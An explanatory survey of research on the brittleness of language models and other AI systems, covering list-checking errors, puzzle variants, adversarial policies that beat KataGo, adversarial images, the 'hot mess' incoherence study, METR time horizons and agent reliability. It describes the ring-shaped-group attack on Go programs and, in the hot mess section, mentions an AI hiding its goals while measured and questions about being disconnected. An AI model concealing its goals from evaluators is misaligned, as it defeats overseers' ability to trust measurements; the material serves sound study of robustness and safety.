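*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on a task that leaves little room for misreading: saying whether a short list contains a given item, such as whether the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry} contains "apple". The study used 22 sets of four words or numbers, listed each set in every possible order, and put the questions into 960 English templates and 1,920 Python templates, for a total of more than 60 million queries. The models always produced their most probable next token, so the errors did not come from random sampling.

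Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 32B. The models still gave roughly 800,000 wrong answers to a question that a young child could answer, and the errors depended on details irrelevant to set membership. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) does not contain the character sequence East, but got the question wrong when the same set was written as (Hearts, Spades, Clubs).

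A misreading of the question can't explain both answers, because no single reading makes "no" right for one order and "yes" right for the other. "Character sequence" is an odd phrase, and a reader might take it to mean the letters e-a-s-t inside the words rather than a whole word, but those letters aren't there in either order.

Hergert and colleagues sometimes removed a word from a set and asked whether the set contained it. Most of the models wrongly said yes more often to these questions than to questions about an outsider. Llama 3.1 8B did so 1.5% of the time for removed words and 0.6% for outsiders, while the two 70B Llama models showed practically no difference. A misreading might explain the pattern, since someone who hears "Hearts, Diamonds, Clubs" may think of the suits in a pack of cards, which include Spades. However, a model that consistently took the question this way would say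 yes to nearly all the questions about removed words.

Users can't easily protect themselves through careful phrasing either, because the best phrasing varied by model. Some models did better when the set came before the word in question, and others when it came after. In one family of 480 English templates, no template produced a perfect score on all seven models.

All the models had to answer in a single word, and none was a reasoning model or a leading commercial system. The results are good evidence that a model can answer a question correctly thousands of times without having a dependable grasp of what a set is, but we can't infer from them how often a current assistant would make the same mistake.

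### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on multiple-choice questions from six well-known benchmarks. Some of their changes to the questions introduced typos, deleted small words or added extra spaces. Others padded the question with quotation marks or blank lines, or added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. An automatic judge checked samples of every type of change, and three experts checked the riskiest types. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

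The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

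Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change in its group. This exaggerates the problem, because the lowest of several scores is partly due to chance. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so they can't fully separate brittleness from the normal variation between runs of the same prompt.

They handle this by splitting up the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then

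Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) comes from some questions being harder than others, and V(prompt) from the model answering the same question correctly in one version and wrongly in another. A question adds nothing to V(prompt) if the model gets it right in every version, and adds the most if the model gets it right in half of them (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, before averaging over the questions). V(prompt) made up about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits because of the single runs. The shares don't measure how often a model is wrong, since wording could cause most of the errors even in a model that makes very few.

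Misreading is a weak explanation of this pattern. A typo can turn one word into another, so some of the losses in the first column may be misreadings. But if models tended to misread particular wordings, paraphrasing should have the largest effect, because it replaces the wording altogether. It had the smallest effect on four of the five models in the table. Padding a question with quotation marks and blank lines should hardly change how it is understood, yet Llama 3.1 8B lost more than a fifth of its answers when this was done. However, GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by tidying their language, which would hide some of the harm from paraphrasing. GPT-5 also lost far more from paraphrases than from padding, so misreading remains a possibility for that model.

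Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning first, but its average loss from three kinds of damage to words fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Even small losses matter when people choose between models with similar scores. Among the six open-weight models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and the proof takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

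*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit of this kind. All ten models tested did worse on the trivial versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
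| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

The people who wrote the trivial versions were told to check that large models got them wrong, and to try another edit if the models got one right. The scores therefore show that it isn't hard to find easy variants of famous puzzles that models fail, but they don't measure how often models fail on easy variants in general.

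These failures also don't fit the definition of brittleness as they stand, because the edit changes the right answer and a good system should respond to it. Malek and colleagues added a better comparison for 64 of the puzzles. They had models rewrite the trivial version, changing only the story, so that the chameleons became fans of three football clubs. All nine models in this comparison did better with the unfamiliar story. GPT-4o scored 52% on the unfamiliar versions and 33% on the familiar ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% and 55%. The selection was uneven here too, because each new story was redone until the model that wrote it could also solve it. This probably widened the gap, particularly for the models that did the rewriting.

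Their main explanation is memorisation. In 38 of o1's 97 answers to the trivial versions, they found assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. In 22 of those 38, o1's answer was wrong and nearly the same as the original puzzle's solution.

A more charitable explanation is that the model responds as a person might to a slightly wrong version of a famous riddle, by assuming that the speaker has misquoted it and answering the riddle they probably meant. One of o1's answers seems to fit this explanation. The puzzle was a version of the Linda problem that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. Its answer described the question as a version of the well-known problem, set out the options "in the classic form", and chose the bank teller. A helpful person who suspected a misquotation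 would usually have mentioned it, but the answer makes sense for the question o1 described.

Other answers don't support this reading. Asked about five ducks standing around a chicken, o1 said there were three ducks and explained that one of them was nicknamed "Chicken". It would not have needed to make the words fit the old answer if it thought they were a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to get four people and their supplies across a river in a boat that carries 300 kg, instead of the original 100 kg. It worked out that the total was 290 kg and within the limit, then wrote that they couldn't all go together because the boat carried only 300 kg. Its plan of five crossings included one with a load of 170 kg, which is over the original limit, so the model was solving neither the original puzzle nor the new one.

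People make a related mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most say two, although they know that Noah built the ark. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in 1981. In 1991, Lynne Reder and Gayle Kusbit tested whether people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question that was meant. They told some people to ignore such mistakes and others to catch them. Catching the mistakes should have been easy if people normally noticed them, but those who had to catch them were slower and less accurate. They had apparently matched the question to what they knew without checking every word.

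Experimenters could test the puzzles similarly by telling the model that the wording is deliberate and differs from the famous version. A model that had assumed a misquotation should then answer correctly without a hint about the solution. If it still gave the old answer, it had either missed the change or failed to use it in place of the familiar solution. Malek and colleagues didn't include this condition, so some of the errors may have come from assuming a misquotation. The Moses illusion is also a reason not to treat such errors as peculiar to machines, though an adult who has just worked out that 290 is less than 300 would be unlikely to order five crossings.

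In another of their tests, models had to pick the negation of a logical formula from four options. The formulas used either single letters or random 20-letter strings as names. On the most complicated formulas, o3 was right 88% of the time with letters (±11 points) and 62% with strings (±16 points). No charitable reading of this drop seems available, because the names have no meaning to misread. But long strings are harder to copy and would slow a person down too, so part of the drop may come from the extra work of handling them.

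The strongest model did best in the puzzle experiment as well. On the 64 puzzles with three versions, o3 scored about the same on the originals (73%) as on the trivial ones (75%). Newer models may have improved further, but none of these studies covers a leading model from 2026, and the most recent commercial system in them is Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Li and colleagues did test models from 2026 on their paired questions, and several still applied a constraint after a small edit had removed it. Those models failed to respond to a change that matters, but this result doesn't show how they handle typos or a different word order.

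### The test of Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people do in psychological experiments. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, its training data held more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people. The article also reports that when researchers told the model "Please choose option A", it kept giving the answers it had learned. This has become a popular example of an AI system not following a plain instruction.

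In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) replaced the description of each experiment with an instruction to output the letter J whenever a certain marker appeared. The marker stood before every choice in the text, so a model that followed this instruction would always choose J. They measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices that real participants had made, in the four experiments where it normally predicts people best. They didn't report how often it chose J.

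If Centaur had followed its instructions, its predictions should have become very poor. They did get worse, but they still beat those of psychologists' specialised models in all four experiments. When the text contained only the sequence of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models in two experiments. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice, and doesn't truly understand instructions.

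The second result is good evidence for the cues. The first is less convincing as evidence about understanding, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, not to obey an order. The text below the order to choose J still contained the record of a participant who had often chosen something else. A careful human forecaster who understood every word might conclude that this participant was ignoring the order, and predict the next choice from the earlier ones. On that view, Centaur performed a different task from the one Liu and Ding intended, and did it quite well. An experimenter could check this by removing the record and leaving only the order.

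Centaur changed its answers too little when the task changed, so "brittle" is the wrong word for this result, whichever explanation is right. A brittle system changes its answers even when the task stays the same. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the experiment shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the larger project, since it covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text.

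### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A system can make silly mistakes and still be very capable, though sceptics often infer otherwise. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

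Wang and colleagues' first attack worked by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. KataGo then lost under the scoring rules for computer Go, which gave it no points for an area where a few enemy stones remained. Many human players would have treated those stones as dead and awarded KataGo the game, so one could blame the rules, although KataGo had trained under them. The attack also worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, meaning that it barely looked ahead through possible moves or didn't look ahead at all. Once they stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, the attack lost every one of 1,000 games.

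The second attack, which does not depend on the scoring, exploits the fact that KataGo rates large ring-shaped groups of its own stones as safe when they are about to be captured. The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where Wang and colleagues estimate it is already much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

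The attacker loses to amateurs who would themselves lose to KataGo. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anybody.

KataGo's own estimates of who will win rule out the possibility that it was pursuing a different aim or had seen something in these positions that people miss. In these games, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before, and then predicted defeat. It was playing to win, and its earlier estimates were wrong by its own standard.

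KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from the kind of position the attack exploited. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different version of the same strategy to win 47% of 400 games against the updated KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences more thoroughly:

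- **More practice on dangerous positions.** They tested the KataGo network of May 2024, which had much more of this training. A new attacker won 56% of games against it, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier attackers it had trained against. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at a lower search setting that is still superhuman.
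- **A different kind of neural network.** They built a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. Attacks of the same type beat it too.

The defences gave some protection. Attackers generally needed more computing power against a hardened program, and won less often when it searched deeply. But each defence seemed to teach the program particular examples of the dangerous shape instead of the general idea. People who have seen the trick once find the variants about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is partly responsible, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

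These results show that a childish error doesn't imply low ability, at least in Go. They don't show that a language model that fails a simple request is superhuman, because the evidence for KataGo's strength comes from its results in ordinary games. The opponent also searched hard for a weakness in KataGo, whereas people came across the car-wash failure by asking an everyday question. Training has advanced since 2024, and later Go programs may defend themselves better.

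### Are adversarial images bugs or features?

Image classifiers have a similar weakness, and the argument over what it means is the closest parallel to the argument about language models. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a system get it wrong. For example, researchers can make a classifier label a cat as a dog with changes too small for a person to see. For several years, most researchers regarded this as a defect, perhaps caused by too little data or by quirks of the networks.

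Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that many adversarial examples are "not bugs" but features. By a feature they mean any quantity f(x) that a program can compute from an image x. Suppose there are two kinds of image, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if this is still true after an opponent has made the worst small change δ to every image:

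average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) > 0

Some features of an image help to predict its label, but a tiny change to the image can make those features predict the wrong label. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't stop it from relying on them, and people apparently don't use them.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary photographs in ten categories and altered each one imperceptibly, so that an existing classifier put it in the next category. They then relabelled the photographs to match. Cats were labelled "deer" and deer were labelled "dog", so to a person every photograph looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier only on these photographs and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. It was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from what a person can see in the training photographs,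 it would have called cats deer. It must have learned to recognise cats from the invisible alterations, so those alterations contained a pattern that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

This is the best evidence for an "alien" understanding behind a machine's mistake. The classifier that mistakes the altered cat for a dog is responding to a pattern that does correlate with dogs. Preetum Nakkiran showed in the same year that this explanation doesn't cover every case. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled a classifier just as well, but training a new classifier on them taught it nothing useful about normal photographs, so they appear to be plain bugs. Researchers therefore need to run this training test before treating an image that fools a classifier as evidence of a hidden pattern.

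The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the pattern may be an artefact produced by the way the system processes its input, rather than a bug or a real property of the object. He compares it to a lens flare in a photograph, which comes from light interacting with the lens of a working camera. Someone who understands the flare can use it to work out where the sun was, but someone who doesn't may mistake it for a bright object hanging in the air. Buckner concludes that it would be wasteful to discard such patterns and dangerous to rely on them naively.

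The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that a pattern predicts labels in photographs like the ones they used, but not why. The pattern could reflect something about dogs, such as a fine fur texture that people overlook. It could also reflect how people photograph dogs or how the files were compressed, and then it might vanish in pictures from another source. Finding out would require identifying the pattern and testing it under new conditions, which is difficult when no person can see it.

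An image classifier may rely on a real pattern that is wrong for its task. Someone who asks what animal is in a picture wants an answer that doesn't change when a few pixels do, because the animal is still the same. If the answer does change, the classifier is brittle at that task, even though it responded consistently to the feature it relies on, which the new pixels altered. "Alien" and "brittle" can therefore both accurately describe the same error, and showing that the system followed a real regularity doesn't rule out brittleness.

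Anyone who attributes a language model's error to alien understanding should therefore be able to name the regularity behind it, or at least show that it predicts correct answers in new cases. The regularity is easy to name for the trivial puzzles: a text that begins like a famous riddle usually continues with the famous answer, and a system that learns from text will pick this up. But that regularity isn't alien, and a student who relied on it in an exam would get no credit for an unusual interpretation. Nobody has identified a regularity for the playing cards. Unless someone shows that Spades coming before Clubs is informative about East, the simplest explanation of that mistake is that the model's ability to check a list is brittle.

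## Systematic errors and random errors

The models that checked lists wrongly would have repeated each mistake every time they were asked the same question, because the experimenters had turned off random token sampling. When sampling is on, as it normally is, asking a model the same question many times can help show whether a mistake is systematic or random.

The system that read the library loan's date in the American order gave 3 April every time. If a system reads the date correctly but counts days badly, its answers are more likely to vary around the correct one, 3 May, with 2 May in one run and 5 May in another. We should therefore expect a stable but unusual reading of a question to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, and that answer should be correct for a different question.

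There are exceptions in both directions. A brittle shortcut can be just as consistent, since a model that gives a famous riddle's answer to anything resembling the riddle may do so in every run. A model can also switch between readings. If it reads 3/4 as an American date in half its runs, its answers will vary, but only between 3 April and 3 May. Testers therefore need to look at which wrong answers occur as well as how often.

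Questions with only two possible answers hide the cause of a consistent error. Most of the models in Wunderlich's car-wash test chose walking in all ten runs. Momentary lapses can hardly explain that, but either a fixed misreading or a strong learned preference for walking short distances would.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error repeats from run to run. They used a standard formula from statistics:

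error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from their average. Statisticians usually calculate both by training a model many times on different data. Hägele and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and compared the answers it gave when asked the same question repeatedly.

For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Let f be the same kind of list for the option the model chose in one run, and let m be the average of f over all runs. Then

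error = average of ‖y − f‖²

bias² = ‖y − m‖²

variance = average of ‖f − m‖²

where the double bars mean that one squares the difference for each option and adds up the results. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals cover all the questions in a test. An incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value near 1 means that hardly any of its error is persistent.

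Suppose two models take a test of ten questions with four options each, and both are right 70% of the time. The "firm" model always gets the same seven questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other three. The "scattered" model picks the correct option in 70% of its runs on every question and each wrong option in 10%. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with the correct option listed first, so its bias² is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, with 1 from the correct option it missed and 1 from the wrong option it chose. The average error is therefore 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the remaining 0.48 is variance.

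| Average per question | Firm | Scattered | Wavering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Error | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bias² | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The "wavering" model is also right in 70% of its runs on every question, but it always picks the same wrong option in the other 30%, as it might if it switched between two readings of the question. Its incoherence is close to the scattered model's, so this measure can't reliably distinguish a model that switches between two readings from one whose ability fails at random.

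A persistent error could come from a misreading, a firm misconception or a lack of ability. Hägele and colleagues assumed that the answer keys were correct, so they would also count a model as biased if it consistently contradicted a faulty key.

When a model always gives one of two answers to a question, its incoherence equals its success rate. If it is right with probability p, the error is 2(1 − p) and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by the error gives p. GPT-5, which was right in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs, would have an incoherence of 0.7 on the car-wash question, and a model that always said "walk" would have 0. On such questions, a model's incoherence rises as it is right more often, until it makes no errors at all.

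### From an informal survey to experiments

The idea behind the paper comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. A common fear is that a very intelligent AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal with complete consistency. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that intelligence brings such consistency. He observed that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet constantly undermine their own plans. He thought that when language models did something unexpected, they were almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal, and their behaviour depended on small details of wording and on chance.

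He tested the idea with the help of 14 acquaintances who had a PhD or were studying for one. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well one consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, both among living creatures and among organisations and AI models.

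Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot study. The people who ranked coherence often disagreed with one another, which suggests they understood the question differently. He also pointed out that people may judge a clever creature incoherent when they have failed to follow its plans. The survey is therefore evidence about how a small group of scientists uses the word "coherent", and only weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

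The 2026 experiments replaced these opinions with repeated runs. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, and collected at least 30 answers to each question. They used four kinds of task:

- **Multiple-choice questions** on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).
- **Programming tasks** from SWE-bench Verified, for which they recorded which of the hidden tests each attempt passed.
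- **Questions about safety**, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.
- **A mathematical exercise** in which small models, trained for the purpose, had to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface.

On the multiple-choice questions, the 30 answers came from three runs with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question. The variance therefore reflects both chance and sensitivity to irrelevant context, which is a form of brittleness.

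Incoherence increased with the length of a model's reasoning on all of these tasks, and with the number of actions on the programming tasks. When asked one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every run. Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different answers to the same question. Answers that followed longer reasoning were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate.

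When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning longer therefore may not make a model inconsistent. A model may instead reason longer in runs where it has already gone wrong.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini also lowered incoherence. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore works well against scattered errors but does not correct a stable misreading. It is also often impractical for agents, because an action such as deleting a file may be impossible to undo.

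### Larger models and harder questions

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, but Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's larger Llama 3 models were no less coherent than the smaller ones on the hardest MMLU questions.

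Part of this pattern may come from how incoherence is calculated. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question and a larger one gets it right in three runs out of ten, incoherence on that question rises from 0 to 0.3, even though the larger model is better. On easy questions, a larger model may stop making occasional slips, so that most of its remaining errors are ones it makes every time and its incoherence falls.

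In the mathematical exercise, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger, so variance made up a greater share of the larger models' error. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. The models had at most about 5 million weights and were trained on a single artificial task, so it is doubtful whether the result applies to large language models.

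### Objections to the hot mess paper

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, RobertM argues that the technical measure of incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by the word. The measure describes what kind of errors a model makes but not how many. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. It counts as highly incoherent because nearly all its error comes from variance, even though its total error is very small. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, because none of its error comes from variance.

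One of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of this criticism, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author distinguished this from other kinds of coherence the team had not studied, such as whether a model's errors within a single run fit together. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". The new name is clearer, but readers still have to remember that a highly incoherent model may rarely be wrong.

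RobertM also complained that the paper draws conclusions about goals from errors that have nothing to do with goals. The small models in the mathematical exercise had high bias because they could not do the task, not because they were pursuing a different goal. Most persistent errors in a science test also come from inability. Another commenter partly defended the paper, arguing that a system with strong abilities and a wrong goal should fail consistently, so finding mostly scattered failures is at least weak evidence against that combination. RobertM answered that a system hiding its goals would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

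The link between longer reasoning and less consistent answers might also come from the questions rather than the model. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while a longer chain can be made to support almost any of them. Longer answers would then vary more whichever model was answering. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't rule this out, since each question could have this property. The correlation between length and inconsistency is well supported, but its cause is still unknown.

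According to RobertM, the blog post that accompanied the paper claimed more than the experiments showed. The original version presented the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. Its example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry". It also stated that making models larger did not ensure "supercoherence", meaning greater consistency than any human or organisation shows.

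The author who replied accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence", describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and add a paragraph on the limits of their method, but they keep the power plant example. The paper's abstract also still predicts that AI systems are more likely to cause accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal, which is a large extrapolation from exam questions and bug fixes.

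The experiments suggest that a single stable misreading of the instructions explains a smaller share of the error as tasks get longer. The leading models tested date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers. The results are much weaker evidence about short everyday requests, where what the user wants depends on an unstated fact.

### Succeeding half of the time

A model can also look very able or rather undependable depending on the success rate required. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing research organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half of the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

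METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Both figures come from the original set of about 170 tasks, which METR (2026) has since enlarged to 228.

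A model that succeeds half of the time may always succeed at half of the tasks and always fail at the other half, or it may have an even chance at each one. GPT-5's results fall between these two cases. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed third. The tasks it always fails may need a clearer instruction, a corrected test or a better model.

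METR calculates the horizons by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.58, which makes the curve very shallow. If the model had made fatal mistakes at a constant rate throughout a task, its 80% horizon would have been about a third of its 50% horizon, or roughly 93 minutes. The model therefore failed more short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

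Some of this gap may come from the curve itself. METR (2026) found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon but raises the 50% one, and so can make a model appear better at long tasks. METR recalculated the horizons for the later Claude Opus 4.6, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The change could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

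People also fail at trivial tasks, between one time in 200 and one in 100 according to research METR mentions. But a user who wants to leave a system unsupervised often needs a success rate far above 80%. METR says some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Nobody has measured horizons at such levels. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but METR warns against this kind of calculation. A real measurement would need around 300 very different tasks of each approximate length, and far fewer than one in 100 could be faulty. Newer models have created a problem with measuring long horizons too. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

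### Measuring reliability separately

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced time horizons, attributes the growth in these horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of new models. These findings are compatible because the two papers use "reliability" in different senses. A model that makes fewer mistakes within a task can complete longer tasks, but it may still succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next.

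Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The original τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors. Including the faulty tasks made agents look overconfident, because an agent could be sure of a correct solution and still be marked wrong.

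To measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, they ran each task five times and calculated

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it falls towards 0 as the success rate approaches one half. The "firm" model in the earlier example would score 1 and the "scattered" model 0.16, although both are right 70% of the time.

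All the models had low consistency, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. But smaller models may instead score well because they fail some tasks on every run. The formula gives an agent full marks for consistency on a task it can't do at all, though users would be unlikely to call that agent reliable.

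Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random choice of tokens wherever the model allowed it, by setting the temperature to zero, but results still changed between runs. One reason is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they process requests in different combinations, and a tiny difference can change a token and everything after it. Two different outcomes therefore don't show that a model considered two readings of the request.

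The agents coped well when the experimenters made their tools fail or changed the format of the data. Many were more sensitive to harmless rewording of the instruction, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This is evidence of brittleness, though the scores don't show whether the agents misread the new wording. The latest models handled rewordings somewhat better.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. However, an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. On the customer-service tasks, newer models were generally better at reporting higher confidence for their successes than for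 their failures. On GAIA they had not clearly improved at this, and some of the latest had become worse.

These results cover only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, but they show why a high average score can be enough for one use and too low for another. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work. If the same agent issues refunds with nobody checking, one customer in ten may get the wrong result.

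## Whether a superintelligence would misread a plain request

An agent that issues refunds can do only limited damage when it gets an instruction wrong. Writers on AI risk have long worried about similar failures in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. If told to make people happy, for example, it might drug everyone. Many readers find this absurd, because a machine clever enough to do that would surely know that nobody wanted it to.

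Their objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system able to do harm on that scale would understand what people mean by their requests.
2. A system that understands what people mean by a request does what they mean.
3. So no system able to do harm on that scale would do it by taking a request too literally.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Even if the conclusion is true, other dangers remain, such as a superintelligence doing great harm because its owner asked it to.

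### Smiley faces, dopamine drips and Pinker's definition

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

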